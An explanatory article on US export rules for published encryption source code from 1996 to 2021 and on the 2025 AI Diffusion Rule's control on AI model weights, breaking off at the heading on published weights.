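# Export control exemptions for published encryption source code and open model weights

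## How US export rules treat published software and technology

The United States restricts exports of many civilian products that also have military uses, including software, but the restrictions are much looser for software that anyone can already obtain. Since 2000, developers have generally not needed a license to post encryption source code on a public website. The first US export control on AI model weights, which the Commerce Department wrote in January 2025, also excluded published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing that control, and it formally removed the control on November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

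Both exemptions are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, writes and administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act allows Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and require licenses to export them, as GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in a May 2026 decision. The act also makes Commerce solely responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the rules.

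The EAR are broader than their common description as rules for "dual-use" items, which have civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. According to the regulation reprinted in CustomsMobile's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, they cover anything that warrants control, unless another agency has exclusive control of it or part 734 of the regulations excludes it. Under BIS's *Part 734*, everything physically in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made products are also subject to the EAR because they contain enough controlled US content or their makers used certain US technology. Being "subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has jurisdiction. A recipe app written in Denver is subject to the EAR, but its developer can nearly always send it abroad without asking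 for permission.

### Source code, object code and weights

The EAR sort items into commodities, software and technology, a division also used in eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*. Commodities are physical goods, software means programs, and technology means information, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing method, needed to develop, produce or use an item.

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A line such as "price = cost × 1.2" is source code, and anyone who knows the language can see what it does and change it. BIS defines source code as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form. The executable form is object code, which a processor runs directly but which looks to a person like a long series of numbers. Someone who has only the object code can use the program but cannot easily tell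 how it works.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes them as "the numerical parameters that encode an AI model's intelligence". The weights are enough to run the model when combined with its architecture, a comparatively short program that determines how they act on an input. As with object code, a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. But anyone who has the weights can change the model by training it further, which makes them easier to adapt than most compiled programs.

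### What counts as an export

The general definition of an export covers any shipment or transmission out of the United States, "in any manner". Emailing a file to Toronto is an export, and so is carrying it there on a laptop. BIS also counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, even if that person only reads it on a screen. This is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, presumably because running a compiled program teaches the user little about how to build one.

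Some other transfers fall outside the definition even though data leaves the country. For example, a company may store unclassified software on a foreign server if it uses adequate end-to-end encryption and does not deliberately choose a server in a country under a US arms embargo.

BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software* defines "export" separately for encryption software. A person exports such software by making it available on a website that people abroad can reach, unless that person takes adequate precautions against unauthorized transfer. For some products, the precautions include checking each requesting computer's address for signs of a foreign government, warning the recipient that export controls apply, and obtaining an acknowledgment that the software is not for a government user. The general definition of "export" has no clause about websites,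 but a developer of other software could hardly rely on the difference, because a file on a public site will sooner or later be downloaded abroad.

A developer, like anyone else, has obligations to BIS only when they export an item, send it from one foreign country to another, or change its user or use within a foreign country, as the agency explains in *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*.

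### The control list

Whether an export needs a license depends largely on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of specifically controlled items. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Encryption software is in 5D002, where the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. The matching equipment is in 5A002 and the matching technology in 5E002. BIS put its January 2025 control on model weights in 4E091, where the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so it classed weights as technology, not software.

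Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security, anti-terrorism or "encryption items", which together with the destination determine whether the exporter needs a license. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires a license to export such items to any destination except Canada, although a license exception covers most of them.

Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license. However, Commerce can impose a license requirement by private letter. It seems to have done something similar in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic disabled access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States. No export restriction had applied to the models before. The government did not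 publish the order, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) identified the 2018 act as its most likely basis. Under that act, Commerce may "inform" a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but none as broad. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

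### Exporting without a license

An item that matches the description in a control list entry can still be exported without a license in some cases. The item may not be subject to the EAR, a license exception may permit the export, or a note in the control list may remove the item from the entry. In everyday usage, all of these are "exemptions", but their consequences for the exporter are quite different.

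BIS has no jurisdiction over an item that is not subject to the EAR. Under part 734, if the exporter's activity is also outside the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under the regulations and need not read the rest of them.

An item exported under a license exception is still subject to the export regulations. BIS's *§ 740.1 Introduction* defines a license exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise require a license. BIS can suspend or revoke an exporter's right to use one. From 2000, publishers of encryption source code relied on License Exception TSU ("technology and software unrestricted").

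A control list note changes an item's classification. The "mass market" note, for instance, moves consumer encryption products that meet its criteria from 5A002 and 5D002 to the more lightly controlled entries 5A992 and 5D992. These products remain subject to the EAR. An item that a note removes from one entry may fall under another entry or under EAR99.

| | Not subject to the EAR | License exception | Control list note |
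|---|---|---|---|
| Records | None required by the EAR | Exporter must keep records of the transactions | General EAR record-keeping rules still apply |
| Embargoed destinations | EAR embargoes do not reach the item; Treasury sanctions may still affect the deal | Available only where the embargo rules in part 746 allow it | EAR embargoes still apply; Cuba, for example, requires a license for anything subject to the EAR unless an exception fits |
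| Liability | Exporting the item cannot breach the EAR, provided it really is outside them | An exporter who misses a condition may have exported without a required license | An exporter who misreads the note may have done the same, and rules on forbidden users and uses still apply |

In part 740 of the regulations, BIS imposes a record-keeping duty on exports under any exception. Penalties for violating the controls include imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a BIS warning about Chinese chips.

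Even the most complete of these exemptions does not cover every activity involving published software. The EAR regulate certain activities as well as items, including work by US persons that relates to nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. An American engineer who helps a foreign missile program use freely downloadable software may therefore need a license for the help, although nobody needs one for the software. Asking BIS to classify a product also does not settle the question of jurisdiction, because section 734.3(d) bars exporters from relying on a classification or an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

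### The rule for published material

Section 734.3(b)(3) places several kinds of information and software outside the EAR. They include the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, the content of university catalog courses, and the contents of patents. The broadest category is whatever is "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software qualifies once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section gives these ways of doing so:

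- subscriptions open to any individual who wants to obtain or buy the information;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, meeting, seminar, trade show or exhibition that the interested public can generally attend;
- unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a publicly available website;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other representation of knowledge to co-authors, reviewers, fundamental researchers or organizers of open conferences, with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

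The words "such as" introduce the list, so other ways of publishing can also qualify. A publisher may charge for access, but the material does not qualify if there is a restriction on passing it along. Disputed cases mostly concern what counts as a restriction.

For most software, the exclusion for published material does not depend on what a program can do or who might want it. BIS has made two exceptions in section 734.7. One covers encryption software classified under 5D002. The other, added in 2020, keeps files for making certain firearms, frames or receivers subject to the EAR when someone posts them online in a form ready for a machine tool or 3D printer. BIS also wrote the exclusion itself. Under section 734.1(c), part 734 describes how far the government has used its legal authority over exports, which leaves open how far that authority extends.

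Suppose an engineer in Ohio writes a program that calculates how heat spreads through metal parts, with no encryption in it. The program is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, but she exports nothing while it stays on her computer. If she emails it to a colleague in Germany, that is an export, and she has to check whether an ECCN covers the program and whether that entry requires a license for Germany. Showing the source code to a visiting researcher from India is a deemed export to India and requires the same check. If she then posts the source code and the compiled program on a public website, where anyone may download them and pass them on, both are published. Even if an ECCN describes the program exactly, she then needs no license and does not have to notify BIS or keep a record of downloads, and a download in Havana does not breach the EAR.

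The result covers only what she posted. If she later builds a faster version and sells it to a few customers under confidentiality terms, that version is subject to the EAR, no matter how much public code it contains. BIS applies the same principle to encryption products that incorporate open source code, and the Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* similarly warns companies that build closed products on the foundation's open source projects.

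### Why encryption was a special case

If the engineer had posted an encryption program in 1997, she would have needed a license, because the rule for published software did not cover encryption source code in electronic form. Section 742.15 still contains the reasoning. Following an executive order and a presidential memorandum of November 1996, BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", not for what a reader might learn from it. On this view, encryption code is a working device, even though it is written as text. The government compared it to encryption hardware, which would not be considered published.

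Because of this distinction, a printed book of encryption source code is still not subject to the EAR, but under the note to section 734.3, the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM is. This result is odd, since a reader could type the code from the book into a computer. Function alone also doesn't explain why encryption is treated differently, since every program has some function. The government also feared the harm encryption could do, and section 742.15 refers to people abroad who might use secrecy against US national security, foreign policy and law enforcement.

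Section 742.15(b) has since removed most public encryption source code from the EAR, and it now requires notice to the government only for non-standard cryptography. Model weights are also far more useful to run than to read, but BIS has never added them to the published items that section 734.7 keeps subject to the EAR.

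## The exemption for public encryption source code, from 2000 to the present

In January 2000, BIS created a license exception for public encryption source code, provided that publishers told the government where to find it. It removed public encryption object code from the EAR in 2011 and public encryption source code in 2016. Since March 2021, it has required notice only when the code uses non-standard cryptography.

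### The 1996 exclusion

Until the end of 1996, most encryption software was a munition in US law, and the State Department licensed its export. On December 30, the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all cryptographic items from the Munitions List except those designed or adapted for military use, and Commerce took them over the same day. The transfer could have freed a good deal of software from export controls, because the EAR did not apply to published programs. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) prevented this in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the rule that added the items to its own list. The rule amended part 734 so that encryption software in 5D002 stayed subject to the EAR "even when publicly available". It made matching changes to the exclusions for fundamental research and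 university courses, so professors could not rely on those instead.

There was a precedent, though it was only two weeks old. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) of December 13 had kept key escrow software subject to the EAR even after publication. (With key escrow, a third party holds a spare key that officials can obtain under legal authority.)

The December 30 rule also introduced the distinction that exempted printed source code from export controls but not the same code on a disk. The government was evidently uneasy about this, since a scanner can turn a printed page back into a file. The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that the administration was still reviewing whether to control "scannable" printed code, and it reserved the option to do so.

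The rule nearly prohibited publishing code electronically. Exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada. BIS and other agencies considered applications case by case, and BIS told exporters to allow 40 days. Putting code on an ordinary open download site counted as an export. To avoid this, a site had to check that every requesting computer was in the United States, warn the recipient about export controls and obtain an acknowledgment, or take other precautions that BIS had approved in writing.

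BIS offered some easier routes, but they suited companies with products to sell. A manufacturer could export software with keys of up to 56 bits if it submitted a satisfactory plan for developing "recoverable" products, which would let officials read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. (Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try.) It had to renew its eligibility every six months by meeting the plan's milestones. Volunteers giving away a library had no business plan to submit and probably didn't want to build in government access.

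Exporters often argue that a control is pointless if foreigners can get the same thing elsewhere, and the EAR had procedures for considering such claims. In the 1996 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration also made those procedures inapplicable to encryption, because President Clinton had determined that encryption exports could harm US interests "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources. BIS itself would later use the argument from foreign availability to justify an exemption.

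### The rule of January 14, 2000

On September 16, 1999, the White House announced a new encryption policy. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) implemented it on January 14, 2000, with an interim final rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Most of the rule concerned commercial products, which companies could now sell to nongovernment customers in most countries after a government review. The rule required no such review for public source code. The bureau said this was partly to take account of the "open source" approach to software development. At the time, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein was also challenging the controls in court.

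The new provision, section 740.13(e), extended License Exception TSU to 5D002 source code that would have qualified as publicly available if BIS had not excluded encryption from the ordinary exemption. It set no limit on key length. A student could therefore publish code with 128-bit keys the day she finished it, while a company selling a product with the same encryption generally had to wait up to 30 days for BIS to review it.

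To decide whether code was public, BIS used the general test in part 734. Under the 1996 text of section 734.7, software was published if people could get it free or for no more than the cost of copying and distributing it. Posting code online was one way to meet this test. In its October 2000 guidance, *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, BIS confirmed that code was also public if it was handed out at open sessions of an international standards body or posted to a newsgroup, an early kind of online discussion forum.

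#### Fees and royalties

Source code did not qualify for TSU if an express agreement required a fee or royalty for commercially producing or selling products developed with it. This condition concerned later commercial use, not the price of a copy. For example, a library that anyone could read and download did not qualify if its developer required companies to pay 2 percent of their sales of any product containing it.

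The Bureau of Export Administration added that copyright, patent or trademark protection would not by itself count as a royalty agreement. Open source licenses usually depend on copyright, because the author keeps the copyright and allows copying on stated terms. If the bureau had treated every license based on copyright as a royalty agreement, the exception would have covered very little of the software it was meant for.

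Developers who charged royalties could use License Exception ENC, the main exception for encryption products. Section 740.17(a)(5)(i) let them export public source code to anyone outside the seven barred countries, including foreign governments, without a review, if they notified BIS by the time of export. The main additional burden was that when a foreign company used the code to develop a product for commercial sale, the exporter had to report the manufacturer's name and address and non-proprietary technical information about the product.

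#### Notice and listed countries

By the time of export, the publisher had to send BIS either the internet address of the source code or a copy of it. The requirement applied only to the initial export, and people who later used the code did not have to notify anyone. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that a notice would take five minutes.

The exception did not permit anyone to "knowingly" export the code, or products developed with it, to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. This ban alone might have defeated the purpose of the exception, because anyone who runs a public website knows that people in those countries may visit it. BIS therefore provided that posting code where anyone could download it did not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export or trigger the "red flags" that oblige an exporter to find out more about a customer.

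The ban still applied to transfers aimed at a particular person. According to *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, a publisher needed a license to email the code to a national of Sudan, for example, or to anyone on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted parties. The publisher did not have to screen downloads for the seven countries, so someone in Sudan could still have downloaded the file. This allowed the government to keep its embargoes without requiring every website to enforce them.

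BIS also exempted publishers from checking the addresses of computers downloading the code, which sellers of some encryption products had to do to keep out foreign governments. Publishers could give technical help to foreigners working with the code, which section 744.9 of the EAR would otherwise have restricted. Foreign companies that built products with the code did not have to submit them to BIS for review or classification, but the ban on knowingly exporting to the seven countries also covered those products.

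### What the rule of October 19, 2000 changed

The January rule extended TSU to source code but did not mention the compiled programs that most people use. Bernstein asked BIS to clarify the rule, and it replied in February that the exception also covered compiled programs that were public, free of licensing or royalty fees, and compiled from qualifying source code. Mozilla, the open source browser project, called this reply the "Bernstein advisory" and dated it February 17. In *Re: BXA on Bernstein Inquiry*, posted to a cryptography mailing list, Crawford (2000) quoted the sentence about compiled programs as the letter's "eye-opener" and reported being unable to deduce it.

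BIS put this answer into the regulations on October 19, in a final rule also called *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Object code compiled from public source code could now be exported under TSU if the publisher met the other requirements and charged nothing except "reasonable and customary fees for reproduction and distribution". A volunteer group could sell its program on a CD for a few dollars to cover costs, but it had to use License Exception ENC if it charged $50 a copy. The bureau explained that it aimed to release software available to the public without charge, such as freeware.

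Source code subject to a royalty agreement stayed under ENC, but the provision moved to section 740.17(b)(4)(i) and now covered object code compiled from such source code. Exporters could also ask BIS to make this software eligible for "de minimis" treatment, and BIS said it would consider national security when deciding these requests. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is generally not subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up only a small share of it. Encryption had been an exception, so even a small US encryption component could bring a foreign product within the EAR.

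The October rule also sped up exports of source code that was not public. Under the January rule, companies had to wait for BIS to review and classify this code before sending it to nongovernment users abroad. From October they could send it as soon as they had submitted a complete classification request.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Export Administration clarified the January rule's description of qualifying source code as "released from EI controls", where EI stands for "encryption items". The phrase meant only that publishers did not have to control access to their download sites. The code was still subject to the EAR, although a reader could have taken the phrase to mean that encryption controls no longer applied to it at all.

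BIS kept the royalty condition, the notification requirement and the ban on knowing exports to the seven countries. It also extended the provision on posting and "knowledge" to object code, but did not update the provision's reference to the ban, which had moved from paragraph (e)(2) to (e)(3).

### Products that contain open source code

Suppose a company takes a free encryption library whose author has notified BIS, builds it into a payroll program, and sells the program abroad without releasing its source code. BIS's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* stated that such a product does not inherit the library's exception. A commercial product with controlled encryption, such as 128-bit encryption, was not eligible for TSU, wherever the encryption came from. The company could generally export the program under ENC, but first had to submit it to BIS for review. Products with an "open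 cryptographic interface", which lets customers insert their own encryption, could not be exported to every country under ENC.

BIS sometimes reminded developers of this directly. LinuxSecurity's *open source encryption components and exporting applications* reproduced an account by the developer of aescrypt, an open source program. After the developer sent in the address of the program's web page, an official read the page and called. She said that anyone exporting an application built with open source encryption components had to submit the application separately. The call suggests that officials looked at some of the notices they received.

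The answer makes sense if the exception depends on what people can inspect and obtain. Anyone, including the government, can read the library's source code, but only the company can read the rest of the payroll program's, and the company may have changed the library or used it badly. If the company published the source code of the whole program, it could use TSU on the same terms as the library's author.

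BIS has kept this principle ever since. In 2002 it wrote it into section 740.13(e), in a provision covering any non-public encryption software that "incorporates or is specially designed to use" public encryption software. Under its current guidance, an item is not publicly available merely because it incorporates or "calls to" open source code, and the company has to evaluate the new item as a whole. A developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by keeping the library in a separate file that the closed program calls.

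The rules for foreign products became less strict. A later rule, *Export administration regulations*, made public source code and its object code eligible for de minimis treatment as soon as the publisher had given notice, without the individual review that BIS had introduced in October 2000. Under the text BIS revised in 2021, a foreign manufacturer does not have to count qualifying public source code as controlled US content. A German company can therefore use an American open source library without bringing its own product under US export rules for that reason alone.

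### How notification worked

BIS's *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, a page of instructions from when TSU covered the code, told publishers to give notice by email with "TSU NOTIFICATION" in the subject line. The email gave the name of the person or company exporting the code, a contact, a phone or fax number, the product's name, the classification 5D002, and the manufacturer if relevant. It also gave the source code's internet address or included a copy of the code. If the code was too large to attach, the publisher could fax it or mail it on a disk.

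Publishers also had to send a copy of the notification to the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland. The coordinator's email address, which BIS's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) printed in the regulations, was at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, which breaks foreign codes. The notifications therefore gave the agency the location of new encryption software.

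Publishers could post their code immediately after emailing the notification, without waiting for a reply. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* said that BIS might check a notification for compliance but, unlike with a classification request, would not issue an official response. Silence from BIS therefore did not confirm that the code qualified, and publishers remained responsible for classifying it correctly.

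Open source projects had a harder time working out when to notify BIS. The rule required notice "by the time of export", which suits a product that is finished before it ships, but many open source projects keep unfinished code on a public server and change it every day. In *Off topic question re Export controls*, Cooper asked how such a project could give notice in advance, and whether it had to keep doing so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised projects to notify BIS once and tell it how to subscribe to the project's mailing list, but Cooper wondered whether this was enough to avoid a fine.

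Under the text of section 740.13(e) that BIS published in 2011, someone who had notified BIS of the code's internet address had to write again only if the address changed, however often they updated the code there. Someone who had instead sent a copy of the code had to send another each time they changed its cryptographic functions, so giving an address was clearly the better choice for an active project.

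### The June 2002 clarifications

On June 6, 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the royalty condition. Under its *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002), all public encryption source code qualified for License Exception TSU once the publisher had given notice, "regardless of whether a fee or royalty is charged" for products developed with it. A developer who wanted a royalty of 2 percent of sales could now use TSU too. BIS presented the change as a simplification, and it was not a large concession, since License Exception ENC had already allowed these exports after notice.

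BIS also changed the test for object code from whether the publisher charged a fee to whether the object code was itself publicly available. Software still had to be free or sold at cost to count as published, so the change probably made no difference for most programs.

| | January 14, 2000 | October 19, 2000 | June 6, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public source code, no royalty | TSU, with notice | TSU, with notice | TSU, with notice |
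| Public source code, royalty on products | ENC, with notice | ENC, with notice | TSU, with notice |
| Free object code compiled from public source code | Not mentioned; a February letter allowed TSU | TSU if the source code qualifies | TSU if the object code is also public |
| Object code sold above cost, compiled from public source code | Not mentioned | ENC | Not TSU; ENC or the mass-market rules |
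| Source code that is not public | ENC, after BIS has reviewed it | ENC, once the exporter has requested classification | ENC, once the exporter has requested review |

In 2002, BIS extended the 1996 exclusion in one respect, by adding mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits. The same rule allowed this software to move, after a review, from 5D002 to the more lightly controlled entry 5D992. Because the exclusion had covered only software in 5D002, copies of the reclassified software offered to the public would otherwise have fallen outside the EAR, like other published software. With the change, companies could export these copies easily, but the copies remained subject to the EAR for almost nine more years.

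### Public object code leaves the EAR in 2011

On January 7, 2011, BIS removed two kinds of public object code from the EAR: the mass-market software it had added to the exclusion in 2002, and object code in 5D002 whose corresponding source code met the conditions of TSU. A company with a mass-market product still had to complete any required registration and classification before its free download was no longer subject to the EAR.

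BIS reasoned that the public could obtain much more mass-market software in 2011 than when Commerce took over encryption controls in the 1990s. Regulations no longer restricted making such software public, and once it was public, it was "by definition" available for download by any end user without restriction. BIS concluded that removing the software from the regulations would have "no effect on export control policy" while simplifying the rules and relieving exporters of any remaining uncertainty about whether they were breaking the law.

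In 2011, BIS argued that jurisdiction over a freely downloadable file achieved nothing, since a publisher could already post the file without violating the EAR, no matter who downloaded it. BIS did not claim that strong encryption had become harmless. Its reasoning differed sharply from the approach of 1996, when the president had ruled out arguments based on availability.

The change had a small effect, despite the claim that it had none. The old exception had barred knowing exports of object code to listed countries, so a developer needed a license to email a compiled program to someone in Iran. Once the program was outside the EAR, the developer no longer needed that license, although other US sanctions might still apply. Such emails were presumably rare compared with anonymous downloads, and BIS's explanation discussed only the downloads.

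Source code remained subject to the EAR. BIS said so explicitly but did not explain why its reasoning did not extend to source code, which anyone could download just as easily. One difference is that publishers of source code still had to notify the government, and BIS may have kept the code within its jurisdiction so that it could enforce this requirement. The result was still strange, because a compiled program might no longer be subject to the EAR even though its source code was.

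By this time the list of barred countries also no longer included Iraq or Libya. The 2011 text barred knowing exports to Country Group E:1, which then consisted of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

### Public source code leaves the EAR in 2016

On September 20, 2016, BIS moved the provision on public source code from License Exception TSU to section 742.15(b). The same rule moved the requirements for mass-market software from section 742.15(b) to the section on License Exception ENC. Public source code had previously been subject to the EAR, with TSU permitting its export. After the change, it was no longer subject to the EAR once the publisher had given notice.

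Most publishers would have noticed little difference, since they still sent the same email. BIS also accepted the old notices, so a project that had notified it under TSU before September 2016 did not have to do so again. But because the exception no longer applied, publishers were no longer bound by its ban on knowing exports to listed countries or by the record-keeping duty, and BIS could no longer suspend a publisher's use of the exception.

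BIS thus showed that it could require notice without keeping jurisdiction over code that met the requirement. But if a publisher forgot to notify BIS, the code was still subject to the EAR, and putting it on a public website was an export that could require a license. The government's jurisdiction over the code therefore depended on a five-minute email that nobody had to answer.

### The March 2021 rule and the current text

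The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the notification requirement for most public encryption source code on March 29, 2021. The change was part of a rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), that mostly updated the control list to match decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls. BIS said it wanted to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security and foreign policy objectives. It kept the requirement for source code that "provides or performs 'non-standard cryptography'" and estimated that notices about public encryption software would fall by 80 percent.

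Part 772 of the EAR defines non-standard cryptography as the use of proprietary or unpublished cryptographic functions, including algorithms and protocols that no recognized international standards body has adopted and that have not otherwise been published. A library that uses a widely adopted standard, such as the US government's Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), does not need a notice, but one built around an encryption method its author has just invented may. The author could argue that posting the source code publishes the method, but emailing the notice is easier.

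Under paragraph (b)(1) of the current provision, in BIS's *Encryption items*, publicly available encryption source code in 5D002 "is not subject to the EAR" if the notification requirements of paragraph (b)(2) are met. Code can be publicly available even if there is an express agreement to pay a fee or royalty for commercial production or sale of products developed with it, so the restriction that BIS dropped in 2002 has not returned.

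Under paragraph (b)(2), publishers of code that uses "non-standard cryptography" must email BIS and the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator the code's internet address or a copy of the code. The rules on updates are the same as in 2011.

Under section 734.17(b)(2), as BIS amended it in 2021, public source code and the "corresponding object code" are both outside the EAR when the source code meets the requirements of section 742.15(b), which has no separate paragraph for object code. A company that offers a free compiled program but keeps its source code secret cannot rely on this provision and has to use the mass-market route, which may involve classifying the product and reporting it to BIS first.

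BIS's general guidance does not fully reflect the 2021 change. Its page about encryption items outside the EAR still says that public source code is exempt only if BIS is notified by email, without limiting this requirement to non-standard cryptography. Following the guidance does no harm, but a developer may send an email that the regulation does not require.

### One library, posted at five dates

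Suppose a developer in Seattle writes a free library that encrypts files with a standard, published algorithm and 128-bit keys. She wants to post the source code and a compiled version on a website where anyone can download both without registering. A user in Iran has also asked her to email the source code.

| Posting date | What she must do before posting the source code | Compiled version | Emailing the source code to the user in Iran |
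|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Get an export license, or keep people abroad from downloading it | Same as for the source code | Needs a license |
| Late 2000 | Send BIS the internet address; TSU then applies | TSU also applies, because it is free | Needs a license |
| Late 2011 | Send BIS and the coordinator the internet address; TSU then applies | Not subject to the EAR, once she has sent the notice for the source code | Needs a license |
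| Late 2016 | Send BIS and the coordinator the internet address; the code is then not subject to the EAR | Not subject to the EAR, once she has sent the notice for the source code | Needs no license under the EAR; Treasury sanctions may apply |
| Today | Nothing | Not subject to the EAR | Needs no license under the EAR; Treasury sanctions may apply |

The largest practical change for her came in January 2000, when she could email BIS instead of getting a license. The later changes affected her legal position more than her daily work. If she had posted the library in 2000, notified BIS and kept it at the same internet address, she would never have had to send another notice, even if she had rewritten most of the code.

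If she replaced the standard algorithm with an unpublished one of her own today, she would have to notify BIS and the coordinator, as she would have in 2016. If a company built her original library into a closed product, the library's exemption would not cover that product, just as TSU would not have covered it in 2000.

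## The 2025 control on model weights and what it left out

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the closed models that took the most computation to train on the Commerce Control List. BIS left out published weights, closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, and models adapted from published ones with limited further training. BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed the entry on weights in November 2026.

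### What 4E091 covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights (which BIS also called "parameters") of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more mathematical operations. It did not cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS reasoned that these are often already public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons.

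BIS used the number of training operations as a rough proxy for what a model can do, because models of the same design generally perform better with more computation. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would not have worked. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

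The technical notes to the entry explain how to count training operations. In a simple network with N parameters, each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to pass forward through the network and 4N to pass backward to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. Developers also use this formula to make rough estimates for language models in which every parameter takes part in every calculation. By this estimate, a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion word fragments takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to put it in 4E091. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion word fragments takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is too few. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, but not data collection and preparation.

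### Who could receive the weights

Exporters needed a license to send these weights to any country, including Canada. BIS eased this requirement for companies from close allies by creating License Exception AIA ("Artificial Intelligence Authorization"), the only exception available for 4E091. Companies from 18 foreign destinations could benefit from it: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten of the European Union's 27 members.

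What mattered most was where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters.

| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Headquartered in the United States or a listed destination, and storing the weights in a facility that meets BIS's security guidelines, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | No license needed, under AIA |
| Headquartered and located in a listed destination, but without such a facility | License needed, with a presumption of approval |
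| Headquartered anywhere else, such as India, Israel, Poland or China | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

BIS's explanation of the rule described this policy inconsistently. It stated that every application for these weights would face a presumption of denial, and a page later that applications for the listed destinations would face a presumption of approval. The regulation, section 742.6(b)(14), applied the presumption of denial only to recipients headquartered outside the listed destinations, which fits the second statement.

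The policy was strict because weights are easy to copy. BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist organization permanent access to everything a model can do, and that it would be hard to stop the weights from spreading further.

The control covered transfers of the weights but placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. A company in California could have sold access to its model to a bank in India, as long as the weights stayed in California. This matched BIS's older view of hosted software. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server is not an export if they cannot download it and receive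 no code, license key or controlled technology.

Because BIS classed weights as technology, showing them to a foreign national inside the United States could be a deemed export. BIS waived the license requirement for permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed destination. An Indian citizen on the permanent staff of an American AI company could therefore have worked with the weights, which the 2026 directive on Anthropic's models would not have allowed.

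### Weights produced abroad

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some weights that had never been in the United States. The rule added section 734.9(l), which made weights that fit 4E091 subject to the EAR if someone produced them abroad using advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. A company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model there on American-designed chips, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, would have needed a license from BIS to send the weights to a customer in Saudi Arabia, or even to another Emirati company. It would have needed the license even if it had finished the training on other equipment.

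Few foreign developers could have avoided the rule by using only other chips. BIS considered it impossible to train a model on this scale without advanced chips and had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

BIS also warned cloud companies about renting out computing power to train 4E091 models for customers headquartered outside the listed destinations. A provider was supposed to treat this as a red flag and ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If it did not ask, and the customer exported them without a license, the provider risked liability for aiding the violation.

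### Published weights

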